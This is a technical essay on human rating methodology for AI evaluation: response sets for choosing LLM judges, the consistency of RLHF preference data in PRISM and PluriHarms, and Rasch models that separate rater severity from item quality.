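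Filtering and estimating prevalence both need a threshold, $\tau$ (tau). An item counts as demeaning if at least a share $\tau$ of raters include "demeaning" in their response sets. For filtering, the team measures how often the judge's and the people's ratings lead to the same decision. For prevalence, it subtracts the people's estimate from the judge's.

A 50% threshold would suppress the joke based on the human response sets, since 90% of them include "Yes". It would also suppress the joke based on Judge A's ratings, but not Judge B's. For a hundred jokes just like this one, the estimated prevalence of demeaning jokes would be 100% using the human or Judge A's ratings and zero using Judge B's. At a 95% threshold, all three estimates would be zero.

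The main argument for response sets is that they let whoever uses the ratings choose this threshold. A children's app might suppress a reply if a fifth of raters could reasonably find it demeaning, while a forum that bans users for demeaning posts might want nearly all raters to agree. Under forced choice, the raters' tie-breaking habits partly set the threshold before the app or forum receives the data.

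But a pick can reflect a judgement about which reading is more likely, not just a habit. Suppose that 48 of the 60 raters who accept both answers pick "No" because they think the colleague will probably laugh. Response sets discard that judgement. They record which options could reasonably apply, so they suit a company that wants to know whether someone could reasonably object. They suit it less well if it wants to know how people would usually take the joke. Raters could tick every option they accept and then mark the best one, which would keep both kinds of information but would require a second click.

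### What happened with real models

According to Guerdan and colleagues' summary, the published study covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement led to performance 31% worse than choosing one by response sets.

The preprint also used 11 tasks, with eight models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small, none of which is current. One task was about toxic online comments, three were about how well one sentence follows from or explains others, and four were about the quality of news summaries. The other three were about whether an article supports a sentence, whether a chatbot's reply is understandable, and whether it uses a given fact. The human ratings came from existing datasets, with only three per item for some tasks and 100 for others. Each model rated about 200 items per task, ten times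 when told to choose the "ONE option that best applies" and ten times when told to choose "ALL options that could reasonably apply".

The models differed widely in how they handled the two formats. For summaries that a model had rated "not fluent" under forced choice, the team estimated how likely it was to accept "fluent" in the other format, and the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across models. This is the firmest result because it comes from actual answers in both formats. It also implies that most of the models differ from people, since the figure for people can't equal all of theirs.

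Guerdan and colleagues found that Mistral Small was the best judge for filtering toxic comments, but it ranked seventh of eight on forced-choice agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced-choice agreement but was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. The team deliberately sampled comments with low rater agreement, so the problem would probably be smaller in a typical batch. The reversal was also milder in an example they released with the code for the final version, where the best judge, o3-Mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

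Some tasks showed no such reversal. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge ranked best by both Cohen's kappa and the error in prevalence. But on the fluency of summaries, one measure based on forced choice ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

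### Nobody asked the people

The human data in these comparisons are much less reliable, because the datasets held only forced choices and the team had to simulate the response sets. It used a single number, $\beta$ (beta), for the chance that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. With 42 "Yes" and 58 "No" answers, a $\beta$ of 0.3 adds 17.4 people to those who accept "Yes" and brings the total to 59.4%. For each task, the team tried values across the range it had estimated for the models.

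The simulation covers only one kind of indecision, in which raters who accept both options always pick the negative one when forced to choose. It also favours the team's preferred measure, because the team judged success by the same simulated response sets that this measure compares. The results are best read as showing that forced choice can select poor judges if people accept second options about as often as these models do. How often people do so is unknown, but a modest experiment with human raters could measure it.

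The size of the effect also depends heavily on $\beta$. Measures based on majority labels led to poor choices even when $\beta$ was small. The best measure that compared full distributions of forced choices worked almost as well as response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 or 0.3. If $\beta$ for human raters is below that, a developer who keeps the distribution of forced choices loses little.

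The team also simulated 50 judges and varied whether they broke ties in the same direction as the raters. When they did, all the agreement measures led to judges of similar quality. When judges and raters broke ties in opposite directions, measures based on majority labels did badly. This supports the explanation that the problem comes from mismatched tie-breaking rather than from indecision itself.

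### If raters have different habits

The model assumes that all raters have the same error rates and tie-breaking probabilities on a given item. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail in practice. Within a single panel, such a failure is fairly harmless. If half of the 60 undecided raters pick "Yes" 20% of the time and the other half 80%, the panel gives 60 "Yes" answers, the same as if all of the undecided raters had tossed a coin.

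Forced choice is riskier when comparing groups. If younger and older raters held the same response sets, but the younger ones who accept both answers picked "Yes" 20% of the time and the older ones 80%, forced choice would show 42% "Yes" among younger raters and 78% among older ones. An analyst would then report a 36-point generation gap in opinion that doesn't exist. Forced choice could also hide a real gap in the same way.

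Applying a correction from one panel to another is also risky. In the panel with the 20% habit, 48 of the 58 people who answer "No" also accept "Yes" (83%). In a panel with the same opinions but the 80% habit, only 12 of the 22 who answer "No" also accept "Yes" (55%). A developer who applied the second panel's 55% to the first would conclude that 74% of raters accept "Yes", when 90% do.

The team's experiments also assume one value of $\beta$ for all the items in a task, although the value should be close to zero for an item that nobody finds ambiguous. If 100 raters call "Happy birthday!" not toxic, a $\beta$ of 0.3 produces an estimate that 30% would accept "toxic", and a filter with a threshold of 25% would suppress the greeting. The experiments couldn't reveal this weakness because the simulated people were built to follow the assumption.

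The assumption about errors matters most when raters and judges make the same mistakes. In the simulations, rater errors had little effect on how response sets ranked the judges, and Guerdan and colleagues conclude in the notes published with their code that even quick, noisy response sets give a robust signal for choosing a judge. The mathematics supports this only under a certain condition, which the simulations met because the judges' deviations from people were random. If hurried raters miss the hurtful reading of a joke and a judge misses it too, their error makes that judge look better. The team also found that when errors favoured one option, they made estimates of prevalence taken directly from human ratings considerably less accurate.

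### Asking the question differently

The easiest fix is often to add the missing information to the item. If the task stated that the colleague jokes about being bald, many of the 60 would no longer accept both answers. According to the notes with the code, it is hard to remove all indeterminacy from qualities such as helpfulness, so some will usually remain.

For a yes-or-no question, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "Maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The joke would then receive 30 "Yes", 10 "No" and 60 "Maybe", which records the complete set of opinions while each rater still clicks only once. The extra option might also save money, because in the simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well for selecting judges as three ratings per item on an underspecified one.

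The instruction matters as much as the option, because without it "Maybe" could also mean "I don't know" or "I would rather not say". The toxicity task illustrates the danger, because its human data combined "no" and "unsure" in one category, while the models chose among "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic". The method also becomes clumsy with more options, since three ordinary options would need four extra ones to cover every combination.

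Response sets work better for longer lists because raters tick every option they accept. They need no more computing than forced choice, but their effect on raters' effort is less certain. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that ticking both boxes may be easier than struggling with a yes-or-no question, but that a long list takes more effort because raters must consider each option separately. They did not time raters, so these are plausible guesses. Results also become imprecise when there are many options and few raters. The team reduced the five-point scales for news summaries to two options because eight ratings per item were too few to estimate how often raters would choose each of the 31 possible sets.

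Raters who can tick several options might tick too many. The prompt asks what "could reasonably apply", and an imaginative person can find a reading under which almost anything could. If everyone ticked everything, a judge that did the same would get a perfect score and a filter would suppress every item. Guerdan and colleagues reply that forced choice hides uncertainty without removing it, and that response sets let the designer decide how to resolve it. That is a fair defence of the format, but it doesn't address how raters would behave. Lazy raters could also tick too few options by stopping at the first acceptable one. Control items such as a death threat would catch some of the over-ticking, since nobody could reasonably mark one as both "toxic" and "not toxic". Items that raters had earlier agreed were open to two readings could help detect raters who tick too few.

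Developers who already have a large forced-choice dataset can collect a small sample of ratings in both formats to estimate how single picks relate to response sets. The notes suggest about 100 paired ratings, while the appendix of the preprint describes 200, one for each item. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing the true relation, but the paired ratings were also simulated, with the same $\beta$ for every item. A real sample should come from raters like the original ones and include both clear and contested items. Raters should probably also answer in the two formats at different times, since having just ticked both boxes may change which single answer they pick.

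A developer with no money for new ratings can still vary $\beta$ and see whether the ranking of judges changes. For the joke, values from 0 to 0.5 give estimates between 42% and 71% for the share of raters who accept "Yes". If the same judge ranks first for every value, this kind of tie-breaking doesn't affect which judge to choose. Otherwise, the forced-choice ratings aren't enough to determine which judge is better.

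Where even that is impractical, the team advises comparing full distributions instead of majority labels, but its advice on how to compare them is inconsistent. The preprint's main text recommends KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on which comes first. An appendix reports that the recommended order performs poorly and the reverse order performs well. The notes with the final code recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same in either order, although the team had criticised it in the preprint as unreliable because it uses forced choices.

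## Do ratings express settled opinions?

The response-set model assumes that each rater would keep endorsing the same options whenever they worked carefully. Survey researchers and psychologists have doubted this since the 1960s. People sometimes answer a question when they have no opinion on it (a "non-attitude"). They may also form an opinion while answering (a "constructed preference") and form a different one if the wording or setting changes. In both cases, a rating may not reliably predict what the same person would say next week.

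### Why answers change

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions over several years. Many people switched sides, yet the totals hardly changed, and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart would have matched less well. Converse showed that such data could fit a model in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random.

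When a question has two sides, people who answer at random give the same answer twice half the time. If 20% of people change their answer between two interviews, the model implies that another 20% also answered at random but happened to repeat themselves, so only 60% hold a real opinion. However, a vague question could produce the same switching among people who all have firm views.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) offers another explanation: most people hold several considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment. Suppose a rater has ten thoughts about the joke on a colleague's baldness, seven in its favour and three against, and answers from the first that occurs to her. She will call the joke acceptable 70% of the time and, if asked twice, give the same answer 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$).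 The 70% reflects the balance of her thoughts rather than guessing, but we can't learn it from a single rating.

### Preference reversals

The preferences people report also depend on how they are asked. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. Someone with settled preferences would rank the bets the same way by either method. In *The construction of preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed two decades of such reversals and concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering. He asked in what sense a preference exists if two equally good methods rank the options differently.

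People's ratings of chatbots can also conflict with their rankings. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models side by side, then rated each conversation on a slider and ranked all four. The top-rated conversation also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Since people gave both judgements in one sitting, they had little time to change their minds. These mismatches are weaker evidence than the bets provide, because classic reversals run in a predictable direction, whereas two conversations that someone liked equally could swap places by chance.

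Two years earlier, the same people had described how they wanted AI to behave. 92.0% agreed that their statement still held, but 46.8% edited theirs when given the chance. People's general wishes may be steadier than their judgements of particular replies, although it is also easy to agree with one's own words.

### Four kinds of response

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this process assumes that people have preferences about the replies, that the rating task captures those preferences, and that combining the ratings recovers the right signal. Perspectivists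 dispute the third assumption. Ghafouri's team says the first two need checking before anyone decides whether to average the ratings or preserve their differences, because neither method can recover an opinion the rater never had.

The team sorts responses into four categories and proposes four tests of consistency. The pairing below is approximate.

| Category | What the rater does | Most relevant test | Suggested treatment |
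|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having an opinion | Repetition: does the same item get a similar rating later? | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view from whatever stands out | Rewording: does an equivalent version get a similar rating? | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the item, misuses the scale or takes a shortcut | Reordering: does the answer depend on what comes first? | Fix the task or screen the raters |
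| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, which may still be forming | Related items: do the answers fit together, and do they pass the other tests? | Use it, and preserve differences between people |

A researcher could ask raters about the joke again a week later, replace "acceptable" with "all right to read out", show the joke after another one instead of before it, or ask for ratings of jokes about a colleague's height.

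No test by itself shows which category a rating belongs to. A rater who constructs a new view each time will fail the repetition test, just as someone with no view does. Ghafouri and colleagues separate the two by looking at the item. They call an unstable rating a non-attitude if they can't think of a reason to have an opinion about the item, and a constructed preference if there are several reasonable ways to judge it. The category therefore depends partly on the researcher's judgement about what other people could care about.

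### What counts as a contradiction?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people chatted with language models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The team used a program to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

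| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Pooled rate | Median rater's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

Two sliders placed at random would be at least 15 points apart about 72% of the time, so even taken at face value, these ratings are far from pure guesswork.

The PluriHarms total of 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings also includes many that the paper's appendix would count as consistent. All 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the team judged three of those equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was meant to be worse, such as a more graphic account of children abusing a cat. The appendix counts a rater as consistent for scoring the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, but the total counts the same gap as inconsistent. The appendix's percentages imply about 106 such cases.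 Counting them as consistent lowers the inconsistency rate from 35.7% to about 20%.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence, and 16.7% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. This seems unlikely to be a considered distinction, although raters in general scored the first request about 15 points higher, perhaps because it sounds more like sabotage. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. Near-duplicates in PluriHarms may therefore have been meant to differ in harmfulness.

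The 136 PRISM pairs have a similar problem. Only 65 had identical replies, and only 44 of those had replies from the same model. In most of the others, the rater had scored two different replies to the same prompt and may have liked one better.

### How 19.9% fits with 56.4%

The pooled inconsistency rate can be far below the median rater's. If one rater contributes 90 pairs and is inconsistent on nine, while two others each contribute five pairs and are inconsistent on three, the pooled rate is 15% and the median is 60%.

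The appendix suggests instead that the two PRISM figures differ because they describe different sets of pairs. At the same similarity threshold, it lists 43,933 pairs with a pooled rate of 54.9%, close to the median of 56.4%. It also refers to 1,396 raters with pairs to test, and 683 pairs would be too few for each rater to have even one.

Most pairs in the larger set can't be repeated judgements. The prompts are identical in 26,582 of the pairs, but people rarely sent the same message twice (26,673 of the 27,172 messages they sent in PRISM were distinct). Nearly all of these pairs must therefore be different replies to a single message, which people saw together and had to compare. Large gaps between the ratings of such replies are normal. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants gave the replies they chose an average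 of 81.7, and the rest 54.1. The 56.4% is therefore weak evidence of how often people contradict themselves, and it doesn't support the claim that the typical PRISM rater does so on more than half of similar items.

### The 44 repeated ratings

The 44 pairs with the same prompt, reply and model are the closest thing in PRISM to a repetition test. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. One rater gave 1 and 47 to a reply that merely repeated the user's question, and the 47 was a measurement artifact.

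These cases show that such contradictions occur, but not how common they are, because the team classified only pairs that were at least 15 points apart. The figure of 57% non-attitudes applies only to those pairs, not to all ratings or even all repeated ratings. The categories also depend on the team's reading of each case. The team classified all 18 cases about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and takes this as a sign that the taxonomy works. But it had assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so the result partly follows from the assumption.

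Some of the cases may have a simpler cause. PRISM scores cluster at 50, where the slider sits until someone moves it. Of the nine PRISM examples that the team prints, four, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50. If the raters never moved the slider, those scores are measurement artifacts. After the first message of a conversation, PRISM also showed two replies from the same model together, so some of the "repeated" ratings may be scores for two identical replies on one screen. Scoring identical replies differently would still be odd, but it wouldn't show that an opinion had changed over time. The greeting's scores of 10 and 100 remain hard to explain, unless the rater was comparing it with the other replies shown beside it.

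### Who gets filtered out?

The team's most alarming result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so this result uses another measure of inconsistency. The team grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random groups of the same rater's scores}}$$

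A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The team split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five from each half, and labeled each prompt by whether most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with draws from the whole panel, removing the less consistent raters changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and removing the more consistent ones changed 11 (7.3%). The reported 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages. The team doesn't report how many labels change when half the panel is removed at random, which would probably flip some close votes too.

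Raters in the more consistent half also gave prompts harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient.

Another explanation is that strict raters may look consistent because they have no room to vary. This is an inference from the formula, and the team did not test it. Under the 15-point rule, for example, someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 can never break the rule, even without reading the prompts. The ratio avoids the simplest form of this problem because it divides by the rater's own overall spread, so this person would get a ratio of about 1.

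But a milder form remains. Suppose a strict rater scores 120 of the prompts at 100, including everything about self-harm, and the other 30 at 0. Her self-harm scores don't vary, so her ratio for that theme is 0. A second rater spreads her scores evenly over 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. She scores five self-harm prompts at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because some are worse than others, so her ratio is 0.86. She looks far less consistent than the strict rater because she made finer distinctions. Her average is also lower, at 50 compared with 80. Enough raters like these two would produce the team's correlation even if none of them contradicted themselves.

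Repeating some prompts would help settle the question, but only if their ratings fell in the middle of the scale. An easier check is whether raters with very low averages also look consistent, since the bottom of the scale leaves as little room for ratings to differ as the top does. The equivalent pair with the fewest large differences was two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, which both averaged 6.

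### Weak preferences and noise

Economists and psychologists have long had a way to treat changeable answers as information. In a random-utility model, each option has a fixed value to a person plus a random amount that differs each time. In a common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the fixed values. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference for it, with a gap of about 1.1, and a developer can reasonably train on that.

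A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) fits this view. Ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%), but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where their first preference was slight. Twenty-nine comparisons are too few to tell whether the slight preferences were real but weak or close to guesswork.

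Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random-utility reading for many constructed preferences, but object that it can't distinguish someone who finds two replies equally good from someone with no opinion, since both choose each reply half the time. This may not matter much for training a reward model, because these choices favour neither reply in the long run. It matters more for measuring disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters have a settled view of the baldness joke, and 80% of that group accept it, while the other 40% toss a coin. The recorded acceptance rate is then 68%, which makes the public look more divided than the people with opinions are, and a model that matched these responses would reproduce the coin tosses too.

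The team also objects that some variation is systematic. If a phrase such as "ignoring alarms" pushes most raters the same way, hiring more raters won't cancel out its effect.

Richer noise models might still cope, because they can discount unreliable raters, as Dawid and Skene's method does, and also allow for confusing items. The team replies that different failures need different remedies. This is a good point, since a clearer question may help someone who is torn but not someone who doesn't care. The team also argues that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards leniency. That argument is weaker, because it relies on the inconsistency ratio and because a model can include a term for each rater's leniency.

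Filtering raters for consistency may remove the more thoughtful ones, because on Zaller and Feldman's account, people who see both sides of an issue answer less steadily than people who see only one. It may also remove a minority view, because it would exclude lenient raters, and leniency can be a real opinion. Li and colleagues found that more educated and more liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, though rater traits explained only about 2% of the variation. However, Ghafouri's team found that demographic traits hardly predicted a rater's ratio, so there is little sign that the filter would exclude a particular demographic group.

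Removing people may also be the wrong remedy. In the team's statistical model of the ratio, differences between harm themes accounted for about half of the variance and differences between raters for about a tenth, so scores seem to depend more on the subject than on the rater. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) instead repeats 20 scenarios for every participant and gives more weight to those who answer more consistently. This keeps everyone in the panel but still favours people who see only one side. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether filtering or weighting produces a better reward model.

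### Building in the checks

Testing consistency is worthwhile even if the disputed percentages are wrong. If anything, their problems show why datasets need planned repeats instead of accidental ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

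They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but not to rank raters precisely. A person who is consistent 80% of the time could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats. One way to define "consistent" is to measure how much attentive people vary on clear cases, such as a reply that is completely off topic, and set the threshold for allowed variation above that. Clear cases tend to fall at the ends of the scale, though, so the threshold may be too strict for items in the middle.

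Rewording is harder because the two versions must mean the same thing. The team offers "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as a valid pair, but an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. It's safer to have several people confirm that two versions are equivalent before treating a difference as a framing effect. Randomly giving each rater one version takes little effort and shows whether wording changes the average rating, but measuring how much it changes individuals' ratings requires showing each person both versions. An "unsure" option would also let people without an opinion say so.

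### Consistent raters can mean different things

A rater can pass all these tests and still disagree with everyone else. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar pairs of model replies were, then judged some pairs again after a long delay, with the replies in reverse order. Each person's judgements were highly stable. Yet Krippendorff's alpha between raters was only 0.329 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.606 for similarity of form. Unstable raters can't explain much of that disagreement. The raters may have judged the replies differently, or had different ideas of what it takes for two texts to mean the same thing.

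The same doubt applies to "helpful". Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have failed an exam, and it replies with a detailed study plan and no sympathy. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative gives the reply 90, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive gives it 20. Each would give the same score next month and rate similar replies consistently. The two may agree entirely that the reply is informative and cold, even though their scores look like a stable difference in values. Asking them to rate information and support separately would show whether they agree. Interviews can also reveal differences in interpretation, as can statistical tests of measurement invariance, which check whether a question works the same way in different groups.

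## Can a rater's habits be separated from the quality of what is rated?

Two raters can agree about what "helpful" means and still give different scores because one is harder to please. Rater severity is a rater's stable tendency to give lower or higher ratings than others to the same items. It is hard to infer from averages. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, describe a 1974 analysis of "Examiner X", who had helped to examine 367 candidates for a British medical qualification. Only 46.3% of them passed, compared with 66.0% of the other candidates. Examiner X was probably a "hawk", as doctors call a harsh examiner, but a fair examiner who saw weaker candidates could have produced the same figures. Likewise, a chatbot with low ratings may be worse than its rivals or may have had harsher raters.

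### Quality minus severity

The many-facet Rasch model estimates quality and severity together. It extends a model of exam answers by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and its "facets" are the things that affect a rating. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, presents a version equivalent to this:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

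On the left are the log-odds of the next higher rating. $P_k$ is the chance that the rater gives a rating of $k$, $P_{k-1}$ is the chance of the rating one step below, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. On the right are four terms:

- $\theta$ (theta) is the quality of the item.
- $\delta$ (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion. Replies may find it harder to score well on accuracy than on grammar.
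- $\rho$ (rho) is the severity of the rater.
- $\tau_k$ (tau) is the category threshold, the difficulty of the step from $k-1$ to $k$. Going from "good" to "excellent" may take a bigger improvement than going from "poor" to "fair".

The unit is the logit, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. With only two categories, "approve" and "reject", the formula gives the chance of approval directly:

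$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta-\rho-\tau)}}$$

If quality is 1 and the other terms are 0, the chance of approval is 0.73. A rater with severity 1 would approve the same reply with probability 0.50. Severity makes less difference when quality is high. At quality 4, the two raters would approve with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95.

### Losing to a worse system

Suppose chatbot X gives replies of quality 1 and chatbot Y gives replies of quality 0.5. A strict rater of severity 1 approves 50% of X's replies, and a lenient rater of severity 0 approves 62% of Y's, so Y gets the higher approval rate even though X is better.

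A researcher can't tell from these ratings alone that anything went wrong, but can if both raters judge the same set of replies. Under the model, when the two disagree about a reply, the lenient rater is the one who approves it 73% of the time, however good or bad the reply is. From this split, the researcher can infer that the raters are one logit apart without knowing how good any of the replies are. Adding that logit to X's result raises its approval from 50% to 73%, the figure it would have had from the lenient rater, and X wins. Eckes considers the main advantage of Rasch models to be that the comparison of raters doesn't depend on which items they judged.

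The overlap can be indirect. If A examines with B, and B with C, the model can compare A with C, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. McManus and colleagues point out that without such a chain, as when four examiners work only at one centre and four others only at another, no analysis can separate the effect of strict examiners at one centre from that of weak candidates there. One examiner who works at both centres connects all eight, but with so little overlap the results are imprecise. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, stresses that the accuracy of linking separate tests depends heavily on how many raters and tasks they share.

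Even trained raters can differ greatly in severity. Eckes analysed essays from a test of German as a foreign language. Eighteen raters had scored the essays on a four-level scale, usually with two raters per essay. The harshest and most lenient raters were 4.64 logits apart. If an essay had even odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring levels from the harshest rater, its odds with the most lenient rater would be about 100 to 1.

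Eckes then calculated a "fair average" for each examinee, the score expected from a rater of average severity. One examinee was rated by the two harshest raters and averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The fair average was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. These two raters agreed well with each other, so checking their agreement would not have revealed the problem. Using fair averages would have changed the level of 53 examinees (17.3%).

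The medical exam was less sensitive to differences between examiners. McManus and colleagues analysed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners had given to 10,145 candidates. Differences between examiners accounted for about 12% of the variance in the model's main effects, but adjusting for them would have changed only 4.1% of the results. Each candidate had 14 marks from ten examiners, so harsh and lenient marking probably largely cancelled out. Most AI datasets have only a handful of raters per item, which makes them closer to the German test. A chatbot's average over hundreds of replies is safer, but only if many different raters contributed to it.

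### What the model assumes

Correcting for a rater's severity assumes that all ratings reflect one underlying scale, that each rater's severity stays the same, and that a stricter rater is stricter by the same number of logits on every item.

Researchers look for failures in the residuals, the differences between the actual ratings and those the model predicts. For a yes-or-no rating, they divide the residual by the spread that the model expects:

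$$z = \frac{x-P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

Here $x$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and $P$ is the predicted chance of approval. The average of $z^2$ over a rater's ratings is a fit statistic called outfit, which should be about 1. A higher value means that the rater is more erratic than the model predicts. A lower value means that the ratings are more regular than predicted, perhaps because the rater stays in the middle of the scale or copies a colleague. A second statistic, infit, gives more weight to ratings that could easily have gone either way, so a single very unlikely rating affects it less. A common rule of thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5.

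For example, the model predicts 95% approval for a reply whose quality is three logits above the rater's severity. Rejecting such a reply gives a $z^2$ of 20. A rater who rejects two out of 20 such replies has an outfit of about 2.05, well over the limit. But a rater who fits the model perfectly would reject two or more about a quarter of the time, so 20 ratings are too few to show that a rater is careless.

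Fit statistics can also miss changes in a rater's severity. Suppose a rater judges replies of quality 1 all day, with severity 0 in the morning and 2 in the afternoon. Approvals fall from 73% to 27%. The model estimates a severity of 1 and predicts a 50% chance of approval for every reply, so every $z^2$ is 1 and both fit statistics are perfect. Sorting the residuals by time would expose the change, since they would be mostly positive in the morning and mostly negative in the afternoon. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) lets severity change over time, with each period's value depending on the one before.

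Severity also leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Even after accounting for severity and criterion difficulty, the model left a typical (root-mean-square) gap of 0.89 points between ratings and predictions on a five-point scale. Large gaps were more common for coherence than for relevance. They may come from local disagreement, a poorly fitting model or something the model leaves out, and the gaps alone don't show which.

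*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that the Rasch tradition treats poor fit as information about the raters or the questions rather than a reason to choose a more flexible model. In one hate speech dataset, the five answer options for a question about genocide didn't work as an ordered scale, so the researchers reduced them to two.

### A stricter group or a different question?

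Measurement invariance requires a question to measure the same construct in the same way in every group, but it allows one group to be stricter than another. In the invented example below, three groups judge whether two replies to someone who has failed an exam are "helpful". The first and third groups take "helpful" to mean "informative", but the third is one logit stricter. The second group takes it to mean "comforting".

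| Reply | Informative | Comforting | Informative, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study plan, no sympathy | 88% | 50% | 73% |
| Sympathy, no study plan | 50% | 88% | 27% |
| Average approval | 69% | 69% | 50% |

The stricter group's approval is 15 points lower for one reply and 23 points lower for the other, but both gaps equal one logit. Both groups place the two replies in the same order and the same distance apart on the logit scale, so a single number corrects for the difference in strictness.

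A single number can't capture how the first two groups differ. They look equally severe because their average approval is the same, but they prefer opposite replies. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which means that two groups rate an item differently even after the analysis accounts for their overall severity. A model that combined these two groups would rate the replies as equally helpful. Approval of the study plan would be 19 points above the prediction in one group and 19 points below it in the other, and these errors would cancel out unless someone sorted the residuals by group.

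Separating a rater's habits from the quality of what is rated requires knowing which groups of raters to compare. Researchers usually start with recorded traits such as age, but *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* finds clusters in the ratings and gives each its own scale. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested measurement invariance among people who rated hate speech on several questions, comparing older with younger raters and high with low scorers on personality traits. Strict invariance failed, but this is limited evidence that the groups interpreted the questions differently, because strict invariance also requires their answers to be equally noisy. The paper notes that the response patterns don't directly show how beliefs about hate speech differ.

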